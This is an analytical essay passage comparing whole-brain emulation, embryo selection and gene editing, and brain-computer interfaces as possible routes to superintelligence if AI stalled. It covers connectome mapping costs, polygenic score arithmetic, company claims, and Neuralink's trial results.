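Mapping a brain's wiring destroys the brain, because technicians must cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph them with an electron microscope. Estimates of the data usually assume a resolution of 10 nanometres. A cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ cubes 10 nanometres wide, so at two bytes per cube its images fill two petabytes, or two million gigabytes. The table applies this calculation to five animals, using brain sizes and neuron counts from Zanichelli and colleagues.

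| Animal | Neurons | Images at 10 nm | Wiring mapped by late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | About 300 | 4–12 terabytes (whole body) | Complete, in about ten animals |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | 160 terabytes | Traced by software, with human correction under way |
| Adult fruit fly | 140,000 | 80 terabytes | Complete |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 million terabytes | About 0.2% of the brain, mostly uncorrected |
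| Human | 86 billion | 2–2.8 billion terabytes | Less than a millionth of the brain, mostly uncorrected |

The website's figures for mice and humans are half as large, which is what one byte per cube would give. Software has also compressed such images by up to 128 times without harming the later tracing. At that rate, images of a human brain would take up about 16 to 22 million terabytes, a very large but conceivable amount.

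Electron microscopes show very little about how each neuron behaved in life, so researchers also record living brains. No team has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once. The closest attempts covered about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and half of a worm's neurons. They usually took 1 to 30 measurements a second, which is too slow to catch every impulse. In mice the record is about a million neurons, a little over 1% of the brain's neurons. Surgeons have recorded about 100 human neurons at a time with a single probe.

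Better instruments may not close this gap, because light scatters in brain tissue and hides the deeper cells. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that it will never be possible to record every neuron in a human brain. Anyone emulating a human would therefore have to infer how most neurons behave from their structure and chemistry alone.

### Turning images into a model

Software lines up the slices, follows each neuron through them and marks the synapses. People then correct the places where it has joined two neurons or split one in two.

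The first team to map the worm, led by John White, did nearly all of this by hand. They traced neurons on printed photographs with coloured pens and published the result in 1986, after 15 years. In 2018, researchers traced 120 neurons in a fly's brain, which took 11.2 hours of human work per neuron. At that rate, a whole fly brain would take about 780 person-years. The FlyWire project, which published the wiring of an adult female fly's brain in 2024, used machine learning for most of the tracing. People spent 33 person-years correcting the map of 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses, or about half an hour per neuron.

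Mammalian brains are harder to map because their neurons are larger and have more complicated shapes. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, in which software had found about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The team had recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the same mouse while it was alive, so researchers can compare wiring with activity. By January 2025, people had corrected the software's tracing of only about 1,700 axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output. A human sample of similar size, taken during epilepsy surgery, contained about 16,000 cells. Expert reviewers spent over 3.5 hours correcting the tracing of each neuron, and had finished 104 when the team released the data.

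Even a perfect wiring map does not show how strongly each synapse acts or how quickly each neuron responds, and a model needs both. These properties depend on molecules that electron microscopes mostly cannot show. Expansion microscopy may help, because it swells the tissue until a light microscope can resolve the synapses, and particular proteins can be labelled at the same time. One team used it to image about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex in 6.5 hours. At that speed, imaging a whole mouse brain in a year would take about 330 microscopes.

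### Why the worm's wiring was not enough

White's map listed about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, where current passes directly between cells. It showed which neurons could affect which others, but not how strongly, or how each neuron responded to its inputs, so it gave biologists only partial information about f in Sandberg and Bostrom's notation.

The missing details have been hard to get. Many worm neurons vary their voltage smoothly instead of firing all-or-nothing impulses, and researchers have measured the electrical properties of only a few. Neurons also release neuropeptides, messengers that can act on cells the releasing neuron has no synapse with. Biologists have so far matched 461 peptide-receptor pairs.

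Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment that tested how well the wiring predicts neural signals. Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons in the worm's head with light and measured the responses of the others, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often travelled differently than predicted, because neurons also communicate outside their synapses. Up to 40 or 50% of synaptic connections can also differ between two worms of the same age and sex. White's team combined data from several animals, so their map may not match any individual worm.

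Worm models have improved slowly. OpenWorm, a volunteer project launched around 2011, produced a simulated worm that could crawl, but its nervous system received no feedback from its body. BAAIWorm (2024) added that feedback, and its simulated worm zigzags towards a chemical much as a real one does. The model has 96 muscles and 136 detailed neurons, fewer than half the neurons in a real worm. Its designers checked only five of the model neurons against electrical recordings. They adjusted the synaptic strengths until the network's activity resembled a real worm's, but many different settings can produce similar activity, so the resemblance does not show that the strengths are correct.

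Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on recordings of neural activity from 284 worms, without using the worms' wiring. The networks predicted activity up to about 20 steps ahead (some 15 to 20 seconds). Their results suggest that predicting nine times further would take recordings from about 8,400 worms. Such a network is a simulation at best, since nothing in it corresponds to the worm's connections.

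Sceptics see this as a warning. An essay on the State of Brain Emulation Report website puts their objection as "How can we possibly hope to get anything bigger than that?" The worm is weaker evidence against emulation than it looks, because few people have had the tools or the money to finish the work. Biologists first controlled worm neurons with light in 2005, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Missing measurements, rather than a lack of computing power, held the work back, since an ordinary home computer can already run a worm model.

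### Models built from the wiring of larger brains

Simulating the fly has gone better. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) turned the FlyWire map into a model of 127,400 neurons. Each one adds up its inputs, gradually leaks charge, and fires when the total crosses a threshold. The team adjusted only the strength of a synapse, which was the same throughout the model. They set it so that stimulating the fly's sugar-sensing neurons would activate a motor neuron that extends its feeding tube. The model then got 91% of 164 predictions right, including predictions about which neurons a real fly needs for feeding or for grooming its antennae.

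That is impressive for a model with one adjusted number, and it suggests that researchers can infer much more about function from a fly's wiring than they could from the worm's. However, the tests covered only two well-studied circuits, and the model has no learning, gap junctions or activity at rest. It includes about 91% of the brain's neurons, which meets the 90% threshold for a whole brain in the 2025 report but not the 95% threshold on the report's website. Shiu co-authored the report and, according to a disclosure on the website, owns equity in Eon Systems.

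Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) connected about 45,000 model neurons as in the fly's visual system, then used machine learning to adjust the connection strengths, which the wiring doesn't show, until the network could detect motion in film clips. The model neurons came to respond most strongly to particular directions of movement, as the real ones do, but only when the team used the correct wiring and knew which synapses excite and which inhibit. In zebrafish, a model of about 3,000 neurons based on one animal's wiring correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position in 20 other fish.

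A video of a simulated fly walking is weak evidence that someone has emulated a fly's brain. Vaxenburg and colleagues (2025) built a virtual fly that walks, flies and makes rapid turns, but its controller is an ordinary artificial neural network trained to imitate real flies. Evidence of emulation would have to show that the brain model itself produces the movements, and that silencing a neuron in the model has the same effect as silencing that neuron in a living fly.

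No one has done anything comparable for a whole mammal brain. The Blue Brain Project's model of rat cortex has 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses, but software placed the connections wherever simulated branches came close together, then removed the excess. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that such a brain is realistic only in a statistical sense. Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 900 minutes of recordings from mouse visual cortex, and it predicted how the neurons would respond to new films. The training did not use the brain's wiring, so the network's success is little evidence about emulation.

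### Running the model

Sandberg and Bostrom point out that even if a computer can in principle follow every rule that a brain does, the calculation might be too large to carry out. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple model neuron needs 0.3 to 4 million calculations a second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. For a whole mouse brain, they estimate about 10¹⁴ calculations a second in their report, but 5 to 10 × 10¹⁵ on their website, which is 50 to 100 times as many. Their website estimate for a human brain is 10¹⁹ calculations a second.

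The two sources agree about memory requirements. Emulating a mouse brain needs one to two terabytes, and a human brain needs one to three petabytes. The best graphics chips of 2025 hold 288 gigabytes each, so a mouse emulation would fit on four to seven chips and a human one on about 3,500 to 10,400. Zanichelli and colleagues consider memory and the speed at which chips exchange data more serious bottlenecks.

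Lu and colleagues ran a brain model with 86 billion neurons on 14,012 older chips. It had 47.8 trillion synapses, between a twentieth and a half of the estimated human total, and ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain. Its wiring came from medical scans that average over thousands of neurons, so it is not a copy of any particular person's brain. The result suggests that a rich organisation could find enough hardware to run a simple human emulation in real time, but nobody has the data to put into one.

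### Cost and time for a mouse and a human

As Schons reports in *Building Brains on a Computer*, the Wellcome Trust estimated in 2023 that 20 electron microscopes could image a mouse brain in about five years for $200–300 million. Correcting errors in the tracing of neurons would cost another $7–21 billion, or $100–300 per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues think the imaging would take 40 to 50 microscopes. But they report that the latest tracing software makes a tenth as many of the most important errors, which could reduce the cost of correction in cubic-millimetre samples to about the cost of imaging. If that held for a whole mouse brain, mapping it would cost around half a billion dollars.

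A human brain has about 2,700 times the volume of a mouse brain. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that imaging one within a decade would take 30,000 electron microscopes. Scaling up the Wellcome figures gives a similar number, about 27,000. At the same cost per cubic millimetre, imaging would cost $500–800 billion, and correction at $100 per neuron would add $8.6 trillion. Researchers would have to cut the cost of correction by a factor of about 860, to about 12 cents per neuron, to bring its total down to $10 billion.

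Two past trends give a rough idea of how long such a cut might take. The full cost of mapping a neuron fell from about $16,500 for the worm in 1986 to about $100 for recent zebrafish work. At that average pace, an 860-fold cut would take about 50 years. The human work needed per fly neuron fell about 24-fold between 2018 and 2024, and at that pace the same cut would take about 13 years. Both trends come from small brains, so 13 years is probably too optimistic for a human brain.

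These figures are for a map, and an emulation would take longer. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human emulation as a matter of when, not if, but "likely a few decades away". One of the 2025 report's authors works at the institute, so this estimate is not an independent check on the report. Sandberg and Bostrom called their roadmap a first draft and stressed how speculative much of it was. A date for human emulation still depends on learning to infer how a whole brain works from its structure, which nobody has done for any mammal.

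### From an emulated person to a superintelligence

A perfect emulation of an ordinary person, running at ordinary speed, would not be superintelligent. Its owners could try to improve on it by running it faster, copying it or editing it.

The simplest change would be to run an emulation faster. Bostrom gives the example of one that runs 10,000 times faster than a brain and could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. Lu's model would have to run at least 650,000 times faster than it does now to match that speed. On the website's estimate for a human brain, Bostrom's emulation would need 10²³ calculations a second. If computing power per dollar kept growing by a factor of 1.5 a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, running it would take about 23 years to become as cheap as running a real-time emulation is today. Even then, cheaper chips might not be enough, because neurons depend on signals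 from one another, and the chips would have to exchange those signals 10,000 times faster too.

Engineers could emulate one outstanding scientist and run a thousand copies at normal speed, each with the original's full training. The copies could divide up a research programme and perhaps form a collective superintelligence, but they would share the original's blind spots. Together they would need between 3.5 and 10 million chips at 2025 memory sizes.

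Editing could bring the largest gains, since it might produce a qualitatively better mind. Engineers could change one copy, test it, and keep the change if it helped. But a random change to a working brain is more likely to harm it than improve it, and choosing good changes takes some understanding of how the brain thinks. Emulation would then lose its main advantage over AI, which is that people could copy a brain without that understanding.

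### Whether emulation could proceed if AI stalled

Researchers already use machine learning to trace neurons, find synapses, compress images and fill in missing values in brain models. Without it, the work would be hopeless for brains larger than an insect's. At the 2018 rate of 11.2 hours per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would take about 390,000 person-years.

Even if progress stalled, researchers could probably finish mapping the brains of flies and fish with today's tools, and could map a mouse brain if someone paid several billion dollars. Mapping a human brain would remain unaffordable until correcting errors in the map became hundreds of times cheaper.

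The AI that could make it cheaper is quite narrow. Tracing software has to recognise cell boundaries in images, and it could keep improving even if language models reached their limits and nobody worked out how to build general intelligence. The research organisation E11 Bio has a chemical alternative, which uses viruses to make neurons produce different mixtures of 18 proteins. These mixtures act as barcodes that let software match up the pieces of a broken neuron. If each protein is either present or absent, there are more than 260,000 possible barcodes. In mouse tissue, they made automatic tracing eight times more accurate. Using them on a human would be harder, because the viruses have to reach the brain while it is alive.

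Learning how structure determines function is a less certain step. Zanichelli and colleagues propose to learn this from small animals, in which researchers can measure both, and then apply it to mammals. Machine learning would probably do much of the fitting, but the main constraint is a shortage of measurements from living animals. If worms, fish and flies turn out to be poor guides to human neurons, emulation could fail even if AI kept advancing.

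A halt in computing progress would harm emulation more than a failure of AI research alone would. Simple emulations might still run in real time on existing chips, but they would be unlikely to run thousands of times faster, and running many copies would remain very expensive. Emulation might then produce digital people but not superintelligence.

Emulation would be a slow backup to AI even if computing kept improving. If AI had failed by 2040 for a reason that did not affect brain scanning, a map of a human brain might still be decades away, and making an emulation superintelligent would take further work.

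## Biological cognitive enhancement

Cognitive enhancement avoids the problems that hold back emulation, because a child's brain grows without anyone having to scan it or understand how it thinks. But current methods give small gains, and the methods that might give large ones are not ready for use in humans.

Stimulant drugs can keep a tired person alert, but clear thinking takes more than alertness. Bostrom considers it implausible that any chemical could dramatically raise a healthy person's intelligence. If a small chemical change could do that without drawbacks, evolution would probably have found it. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critique of genetic testing, cites studies showing that education raises IQ. But most of the ablest people have already had a lot of schooling, so more schooling would bring others closer to their level without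 taking anyone far beyond it.

### The arithmetic of embryo selection

In IVF, doctors fertilise several eggs in a laboratory and transfer one of the resulting embryos to the womb. To select for intelligence, a laboratory reads each embryo's DNA and calculates a polygenic score. Researchers build the score by comparing the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people with their test results. Thousands of genetic variants are each very weakly associated with the results, and the score adds up the variants an embryo carries, weighted by the strength of each association.

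The average benefit of choosing the embryo with the highest score, compared with picking one at random, is

expected gain = E(n) × s × a.

E(n) is the expected highest value among n random draws from a standard normal distribution. The second term, s, is the genetic spread among siblings, as a standard deviation in IQ points. The accuracy, a, is the correlation between the score and the siblings' real genetic differences, so a perfect score has an accuracy of 1.

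*Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) considers the case of a perfect polygenic score and a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points among a couple's embryos. The best of ten embryos would then be expected to score about 1.54 standard deviations above their average, a gain of about 11.5 points. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about the paper, compares this gain to the difference between a clerical and a professional job.

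One can derive the 7.5 figure from the standard deviation of IQ in the population, which is 15. If genes account for half the variance, the genetic standard deviation is 15 × √0.5, or 10.6. The genetic variance among siblings is half that of the population, so their genetic standard deviation is 10.6 / √2, or 7.5.

Real scores are far from perfect. If r is the correlation between a score and IQ, s × a equals 15 × r / √2, and r² is the share of the variance in IQ that the score explains. The r has to come from comparisons between siblings, for reasons explained below. Three values of r² are useful here:

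- Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, used a score that explained 4.3%.
- The critique of genetic testing takes 14% from a large study of siblings as the most that any score built from common variants could explain.
- Nucleus Genomics, a US company that sells embryo screening, claims 19% for the score it launched in September 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026).

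| Embryos to choose from | Perfect score | 2019 score (4.3%) | Estimated ceiling (14%) | Nucleus's claim (19%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 8.7 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 3.4 | 6.1 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 5.5 | 10.0 | 11.6 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 | 7.1 | 12.9 | 15.0 |

Selecting from 1,000 embryos instead of 10 only about doubles the gain in IQ points. Better polygenic scores help more, but the gain grows with the square root of the variance they explain, so a score has to explain four times as much variance to double the gain.

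A typical IVF cycle produces three to eight viable embryos, with a median of five. Older parents have fewer to choose from, because about 35% of embryos have the wrong number of chromosomes when the mother is 35, and 60% when she is 40. The highest-scoring embryo may also fail to implant. If each of five embryos had a 50% chance of leading to a birth (an illustrative figure) and doctors tried them in order of score, the gain calculated from Nucleus's figures would fall from 5.4 points to about 3.0.

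### Small gains and wide uncertainty

Karavani and colleagues tested the arithmetic on simulated embryos. They randomly paired the genomes of young Greek men into 500 couples, simulated ten embryos for each couple, and scored the embryos for IQ. Selecting the top-scoring embryo gave an average gain of about 3 points, or about 2.5 with five embryos.

The study also included 28 real families with an average of almost ten adult children each. It used height, which genetic scores predicted much better than IQ. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only 7 of the families, and in 5 that child was shorter than the family average.

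When parents select an embryo for IQ, the uncertainty in the child's IQ is larger than the expected gain. In the researchers' example, parents of average IQ use a genetic score that explains 15% of the variance in IQ to choose among ten embryos. The child's expected IQ is about 106, but the 95% range runs from 88 to 125, and the child has about a one in four chance of an IQ below 100. These figures assume that the score and the parents' own IQs together account for all the genetic influence, so the real range would be wider.

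Selecting embryos by score can therefore raise the average IQ of many children, even though the score predicts little about one couple's child. This limitation matters less for superintelligence than for the couple, since a society that selected millions of embryos would get the average gain. If every child gained 7 points and the spread stayed the same, people with an IQ above 145 would be about four times as common, but they would not necessarily be cleverer than the cleverest people today.

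### Company claims and independent evidence

Nucleus's announcement advertised a gain of 14 points, which is the expected gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. The useful comparison is with an average embryo, since parents who didn't use the scores would have no reason to end up with the lowest. The company's technical paper puts the gain over an average embryo at about 7 points for ten embryos and 5 for five, which agrees with the formula.

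The 19% is Nucleus's estimate of how much of the variance in underlying ability its score explains. Nucleus tested the score on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry in the UK Biobank, a large British health study, using a short test of verbal and numerical reasoning. Because short tests are noisy, the company adjusted the result upwards. One published estimate of that test's reliability is 0.61. If Nucleus used a similar figure, its score explains about 11.5% of the variance in the test results themselves, and choosing among ten embryos would gain about 5.5 points on that scale.

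The adjustment is reasonable in principle, because genes affect a child's ability but not their luck on a particular test. But it assumes that what remains after removing the noise is general ability rather than skill at that kind of question. The adjustment also explains how the claim can exceed the 14% ceiling, which the sibling study estimated from unadjusted test results.

Researchers at another company that sells genetic prediction published a fuller account of their score. Among 4,642 pairs of British siblings, the score had a standardised effect of 0.355 on the same reasoning test, or 0.456 after the adjustment. With ten embryos, those figures imply gains of 5.8 and 7.4 points. The result among 736 pairs of American siblings and twins was similar before the adjustment and somewhat lower after it. But the company kept its algorithm secret. One reviewer strongly recommended rejecting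 the paper for that reason, and the journal's editor acknowledged that outsiders cannot verify the score's accuracy.

Tests between siblings are essential because a score can reflect more than biology. People who are genetically alike also tend to share regions and social circumstances, as Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* explains. A variant common among rich families may predict good exam results without affecting the brain. Siblings share most of those circumstances, so whatever still predicts differences between them is more likely to be genetic. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* argues that embryo companies need this test more than anyone, since their customers only compare embryos from one family.

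An independent study of twins, *Developmental Correlates of Epigenetic and Polygenic Indices of Cognition and Educational Attainment*, found that a score for educational attainment lost about half its power to predict cognition when the researchers compared non-identical twins with each other, while a score for cognition lost less. This somewhat supports the companies' general method, but the study did not test their products.

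Other assessments are less favourable. The US advertising industry's watchdog found that Nucleus had overstated its accuracy for several traits, including IQ, according to The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026). It objected to the suggestion that Nucleus can identify the smartest embryo in a group, a stronger claim than an average gain of a few points. Nucleus said it would appeal. In NDTV's *Want A Tall, Smart Child?*, researchers who evaluated the scores as they would any medical screening test put the benefit at "perhaps a few IQ points".

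So the gain has probably grown since 2019, and companies may now be able to deliver 3 to 5 IQ points in a typical cycle. That gain is far too small to produce superintelligence. If two parents both have an IQ of 145 and additive genetic effects account for half the variance, their children will average about 122, because much of what made the parents exceptional was not heritable. Selecting the best of ten embryos would raise that average to about 130 by Nucleus's figures, which is still below the parents' IQ.

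### Iterated embryo selection

Shulman and Bostrom expected ordinary embryo selection to have significant but probably not drastic effects over fifty years. They thought selection could do far more if laboratories fitted several generations into the time one child takes to grow up. The procedure has four steps:

1. Score a number of embryos and choose the best.
2. Take stem cells from those embryos and turn them into sperm and eggs, which should take six months or less.
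3. Cross the new sperm and eggs to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until the genetic changes are large.

The idea is older than their paper. *New article on in vitro iterated embryo selection*, an online discussion of who thought of it first, traces it to a 1998 paper by Haley and Visscher.

With a perfect score and ten embryos per cross, five rounds would add roughly 5 × 11.5, or 57 points, in about two and a half years. With Nucleus's figures, they would add about 36. Both totals assume that every round works as well as the first, which is unlikely because selection uses up the genetic variation it depends on and the score would become less accurate. Many of the variants the score counts do not affect the brain themselves but sit near variants that do, and each round of crossing separates some of these pairs. If the gain fell by a fifth each round, which is also an invented figure, five rounds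 would add about 24 points instead of 36, and the total would never exceed 36 even with more rounds.

Crossing close relatives also brings together two copies of harmful genes. To avoid this, a laboratory would need to start with many unrelated donors or use much of its selection to remove the harmful genes. Shulman and Bostrom note that children produced this way would be less closely related to their parents than usual, and more closely related to one another, which might put parents off.

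The procedure depends on making human eggs and sperm from stem cells, which the online reference article *Iterated embryo selection* identifies as the main technical obstacle. By 2018, biologists had grown mouse eggs from stem cells and had produced early precursors of human eggs. These precursors still have to mature and halve their number of chromosomes without error. Karavani and colleagues concluded in 2019 that the technology was not close to use in human reproduction.

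It remains a goal for the companies. According to SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, Jonathan Anomaly of the embryo-screening company Herasight considers it a priority because it would remove the limit on the number of embryos. By Nucleus's figures, going from five embryos to a thousand would raise the gain from 5.4 points to 15, even without repeated rounds.

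### Editing many genes at once

Heritable polygenic editing would change an embryo's DNA at many places instead of choosing among embryos. It would not need a large batch of embryos, and it could introduce variants that neither parent has. If each successful edit added 0.2 IQ points, a hundred would add 20.

Unlike embryo selection, gene editing requires knowing which variants cause differences in cognitive ability. The scores used for selection can rely on a variant that is only near the causal one, because an embryo usually inherits both together, but editing that variant would do nothing. Association studies often identify only the stretch of DNA that contains the causal variant. Scientists would have to find a hundred or more causal variants, each with an effect too small to observe in any one person.

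Each cut also risks damaging DNA elsewhere or changing only some of the embryo's cells, so the risk grows with the number of edits. If each of a hundred edits independently had a 1% chance of causing serious harm, the embryo would have a 63% chance of being seriously harmed. A scientist in China announced the first births of gene-edited children in 2018, but he had tried to change only one gene. Anomaly thinks that editing many genes at once may be "quite a few years away".

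### Side effects of selecting for intelligence

One gene often affects several traits. Karavani and colleagues report that variants associated with higher IQ are also associated with a higher risk of autism and anorexia, but a lower risk of most other psychiatric disorders. According to a calculation in the critique of genetic testing, choosing the best of ten embryos for educational attainment could raise the risk of bipolar disorder by about 40%.

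The second company's study found little sign of such harm. Among more than 5,000 American children, those with higher cognitive scores tended to have fewer symptoms of attention deficit disorder, fewer psychotic-like symptoms and, if anything, slightly fewer autistic traits. But the children were nine or ten, too young for many psychiatric illnesses to appear, and their scores fell within the ordinary human range.

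Stronger selection could cause harm that mild selection does not. Breeding dairy cows and broiler chickens for production has given them serious health problems. Breeders can learn from a failed generation and start again, but it would be unethical to do this with children.

### Extrapolating beyond the present human range

Supporters of iterated selection use a simple model to argue that people could be far cleverer than anyone has been. If intelligence depended on 10,000 variants with equal effects, each as common as its alternative, an average person would carry 10,000 of the 20,000 possible favourable copies, because everyone has two copies of each gene. The standard deviation would be only about 71 copies, so practically everyone who has ever lived would have carried between 9,500 and 10,500, far below the maximum of 20,000.

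By the same arithmetic, a person with all 20,000 favourable copies would be 141 standard deviations above the mean. With a genetic standard deviation of 10.6 points, that is an IQ of about 1,600, a meaningless score. The assumption that effects add up must therefore fail somewhere between the present range and that figure, and no existing data show where. Variants that each help a little might interfere with one another when a person has nearly all of them.

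IQ stops working as a measure at very high levels. It ranks people against a population, and an IQ of 190 is six standard deviations above the mean. Only about eight people now alive should reach that level, which is too few to calibrate a test. The genetic scores are also based on much more modest measures, such as the British reasoning test, which has 13 questions and takes a few minutes. Selecting a genome for an extremely high score on that test might produce someone who is superb at short puzzles but unremarkable at physics.

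Scores are already less accurate for people unlike those in the original data. The second company's score kept only about two-thirds of its effect among African Americans. African Americans are far closer genetically to the Europeans in its data than to an embryo after ten rounds of laboratory selection, at least at the places in the genome that the score measures. Surroundings also change, and the researchers in NDTV point out that the scores come from people now in their fifties and sixties, who grew up with different schools, food and technology.

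Animal breeding shows that selection can take a population well past its original range, so estimates of large gains from selecting for intelligence have some basis. Gains of two or three standard deviations seem plausible if polygenic scores become much better. Predictions of larger gains could be checked only by raising the resulting children.

### How long it would take

That check is slow, because a child conceived with today's methods in 2027 would not finish a doctorate until the 2050s. The child would also have gained only a few IQ points.

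Iterated selection is further from use. If eggs and sperm made from stem cells were safe enough for human use by 2036, which is a guess, five rounds would take until about 2039 and the first children would be adults around 2060. A cautious regulator might want to watch a small first group until they were ten before allowing more, in which case most of the enhanced generation would reach adulthood after 2070. Testing each later improvement to the method in adults would take about another twenty years, unless tests in childhood were good enough.

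Cost and demand would slow enhancement further. In CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*, one woman said she had spent about $10,000 on Nucleus's screening, mainly in the hope of having a healthy child. Parents who use the test for health can select less strongly for intelligence, because the embryo with the lowest risk of disease is rarely the one with the highest cognitive score. If parents give equal weight to four unrelated traits, they gain half as much in each as they would by selecting for that trait alone.

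### What the law allows

The United States is the most permissive large jurisdiction. Karavani and colleagues wrote in 2019 that it did not regulate the purposes for which clinics test embryos, and several companies now sell scores for traits. Live Science objects that there is no agreed standard of accuracy and that little compels companies to reveal the studies behind their products. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine is more cautious than the law. In December 2025 it called polygenic screening "a nascent and unproven technology" and said doctors should not yet use it. Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, reports that scientists are divided.

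Elsewhere the rules were much stricter in 2019. Most of Europe allowed embryo testing only when the risk of a serious medical condition was high, which ruled out scoring embryos for intelligence. In the United Kingdom, a public body decided which conditions clinics could test for. Israel and China did not permit selection for traits.

The more powerful methods face tighter legal limits. The UK's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act, as amended in 2008, lets clinics implant only embryos that have unaltered nuclear DNA and were made from eggs and sperm that came from ovaries and testes. That rules out iterated selection and editing. In 2015 the US Congress barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials of embryos with edited genes, and later budgets renewed the ban. These laws delay the route more than they block it, since parents can travel to any permissive country with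 good clinics, and one would be enough.

### If artificial intelligence failed

Most failures of AI would not affect embryo selection, which needs little computing power, hardly any machine learning, and no theory of intelligence. The critique of genetic testing cites work on blood cell traits in which neural networks predicted no better than a simple statistical method almost twenty years old. If AI research stopped tomorrow, geneticists could still improve their scores by collecting more DNA and giving people better tests.

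A general collapse of research would still stop both biological enhancement and AI. A limit on how intelligent a single mind can be would hold back enhancement more than AI, because developers could speed up or copy an AI but not a person.

For the same reason, enhancement alone seems unlikely to produce more than weak superintelligence. Ten rounds of selection with a near-perfect score might yield people smarter than anyone in history, if the effects kept adding up. A million such people could perhaps form a collective superintelligence, but they would need institutions that let them work together. They would probably have to build AI to get any further.

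Iterated selection would not produce its first adults until about 2060, so a ban on AI would have to last until then. If the ban had a 1% chance of collapsing each year, it would have roughly a 70% chance of lasting that long.

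## Brain-computer interfaces and organisations

Genetic enhancement cannot take effect until a new generation grows up. A brain-computer interface could work on today's adults, and a better organisation would not require changing anyone's brain. Either would be a useful backup if it could produce superintelligence before anyone built human-level AI.

### Why Bostrom expects interfaces to lead back to AI

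Bostrom's first objection is that implant surgery is risky. Electrodes can cause infections and bleeding, and can move out of place. He cites a study in which Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than a comparison group on verbal fluency, selective attention and verbal memory. A severely disabled patient might accept such risks, but a healthy person would want a large benefit. Bostrom doubts that implants would provide one, because a healthy person can get most of the same benefits by looking at a screen.

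He then notes that the human retina can already transmit nearly 10 million bits per second to a visual cortex that is very good at extracting meaning from them. Sending in more data would hardly speed up a person's thinking unless the parts of the brain that make sense of it were faster too. Since those parts include almost the whole brain, a machine that could do their work would be a human-level AI, and its owner would have no reason to implant it.

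Linking brains directly to one another faces a further problem. *SRG 4* reports Bostrom's view that each brain represents concepts in its own way, so there is no standard format for "downloading" a thought from one person to another.

The step from interfaces to AI relies on an extreme case, in which a machine takes over nearly everything the brain does. One reader of the book objected that engineers might reproduce some of the brain's functions long before the rest, and that a hybrid would then outperform both the brain and the machine. This is plausible, but a machine with only some of the brain's abilities could also be used without an implant, so the implant would add only a faster connection.

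### The case for merging with machines

Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, thinks the connection matters a great deal. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, he estimates that a person communicates less than one bit per second, averaged over a day. An AI might communicate trillions, so talking to a human would be "like talking to a tree". Neuralink's long-term aim is to raise the human rate. Musk would start with patients, and wants to give people "superpowers" as well as restore what they had lost.

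He already regards phones and computers as a third layer of the mind, on top of the emotional brain and the cortex. An implant would connect that layer more closely to the other two. He told Axios that he wanted to keep intelligence from being "monopolistically held in a purely digital form by governments and large corporations". In a remark collected by organism.earth, he promises "superhuman cognition" to anyone who wants it. But he concedes that a slow channel makes people work out what matters most, because they can say only a few things, and he expects faster communication to be more verbose.

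Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gives a different reason in his 2017 blog post *The Merge*. He calls a merger "probably our best-case scenario", because two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict. He counts becoming close friends with a chatbot as one possible form of merger. This is a reason to want a merger, but it leaves open whether joining a brain to a computer would create a superintelligence that the computer could not become alone.

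Altman later co-founded Merge Labs, which has raised $252 million. In Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*, his co-founder Alex Blania says that a device to help people use very capable AI is "equally important as AGI itself". Another co-founder, Sumner Norman, calls the brain "the everything interface" and wants to connect to all of it rather than one region. OpenAI explains its investment similarly in *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), which describes interfaces as a way for anyone to "seamlessly interact with AI".

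Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* treats the fusion of people and machines as a breakthrough distinct from artificial general intelligence, "though no doubt related to it". The two are closely related because, in the founders' plans, most of the added intelligence comes from the AI that people would connect to. If AI failed, there would be little worth merging with. Musk and Altman disagree with Bostrom about whether people should be part of the resulting system, but their plans depend on AI at least as much as his argument implies.

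### What implants have achieved

Neuralink's implant records activity in the brain areas that control the hands and arms, and software turns it into cursor movements. Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026, according to company figures collected in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*. By November it had more than 30, Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. The US Food and Drug Administration had by then approved a more advanced trial, but not the implant itself.

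Neuralink measures speed in bits per second. Someone who picks the right square out of 1,024 every second sends ten bits per second, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. An able-bodied person with a mouse averages 8 to 10. Several participants have reached that range, and one passed 10 in his first week. Others have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements that stand for letters. Neuralink says the device has caused no serious harm, although some of its threads retracted in the first participant.

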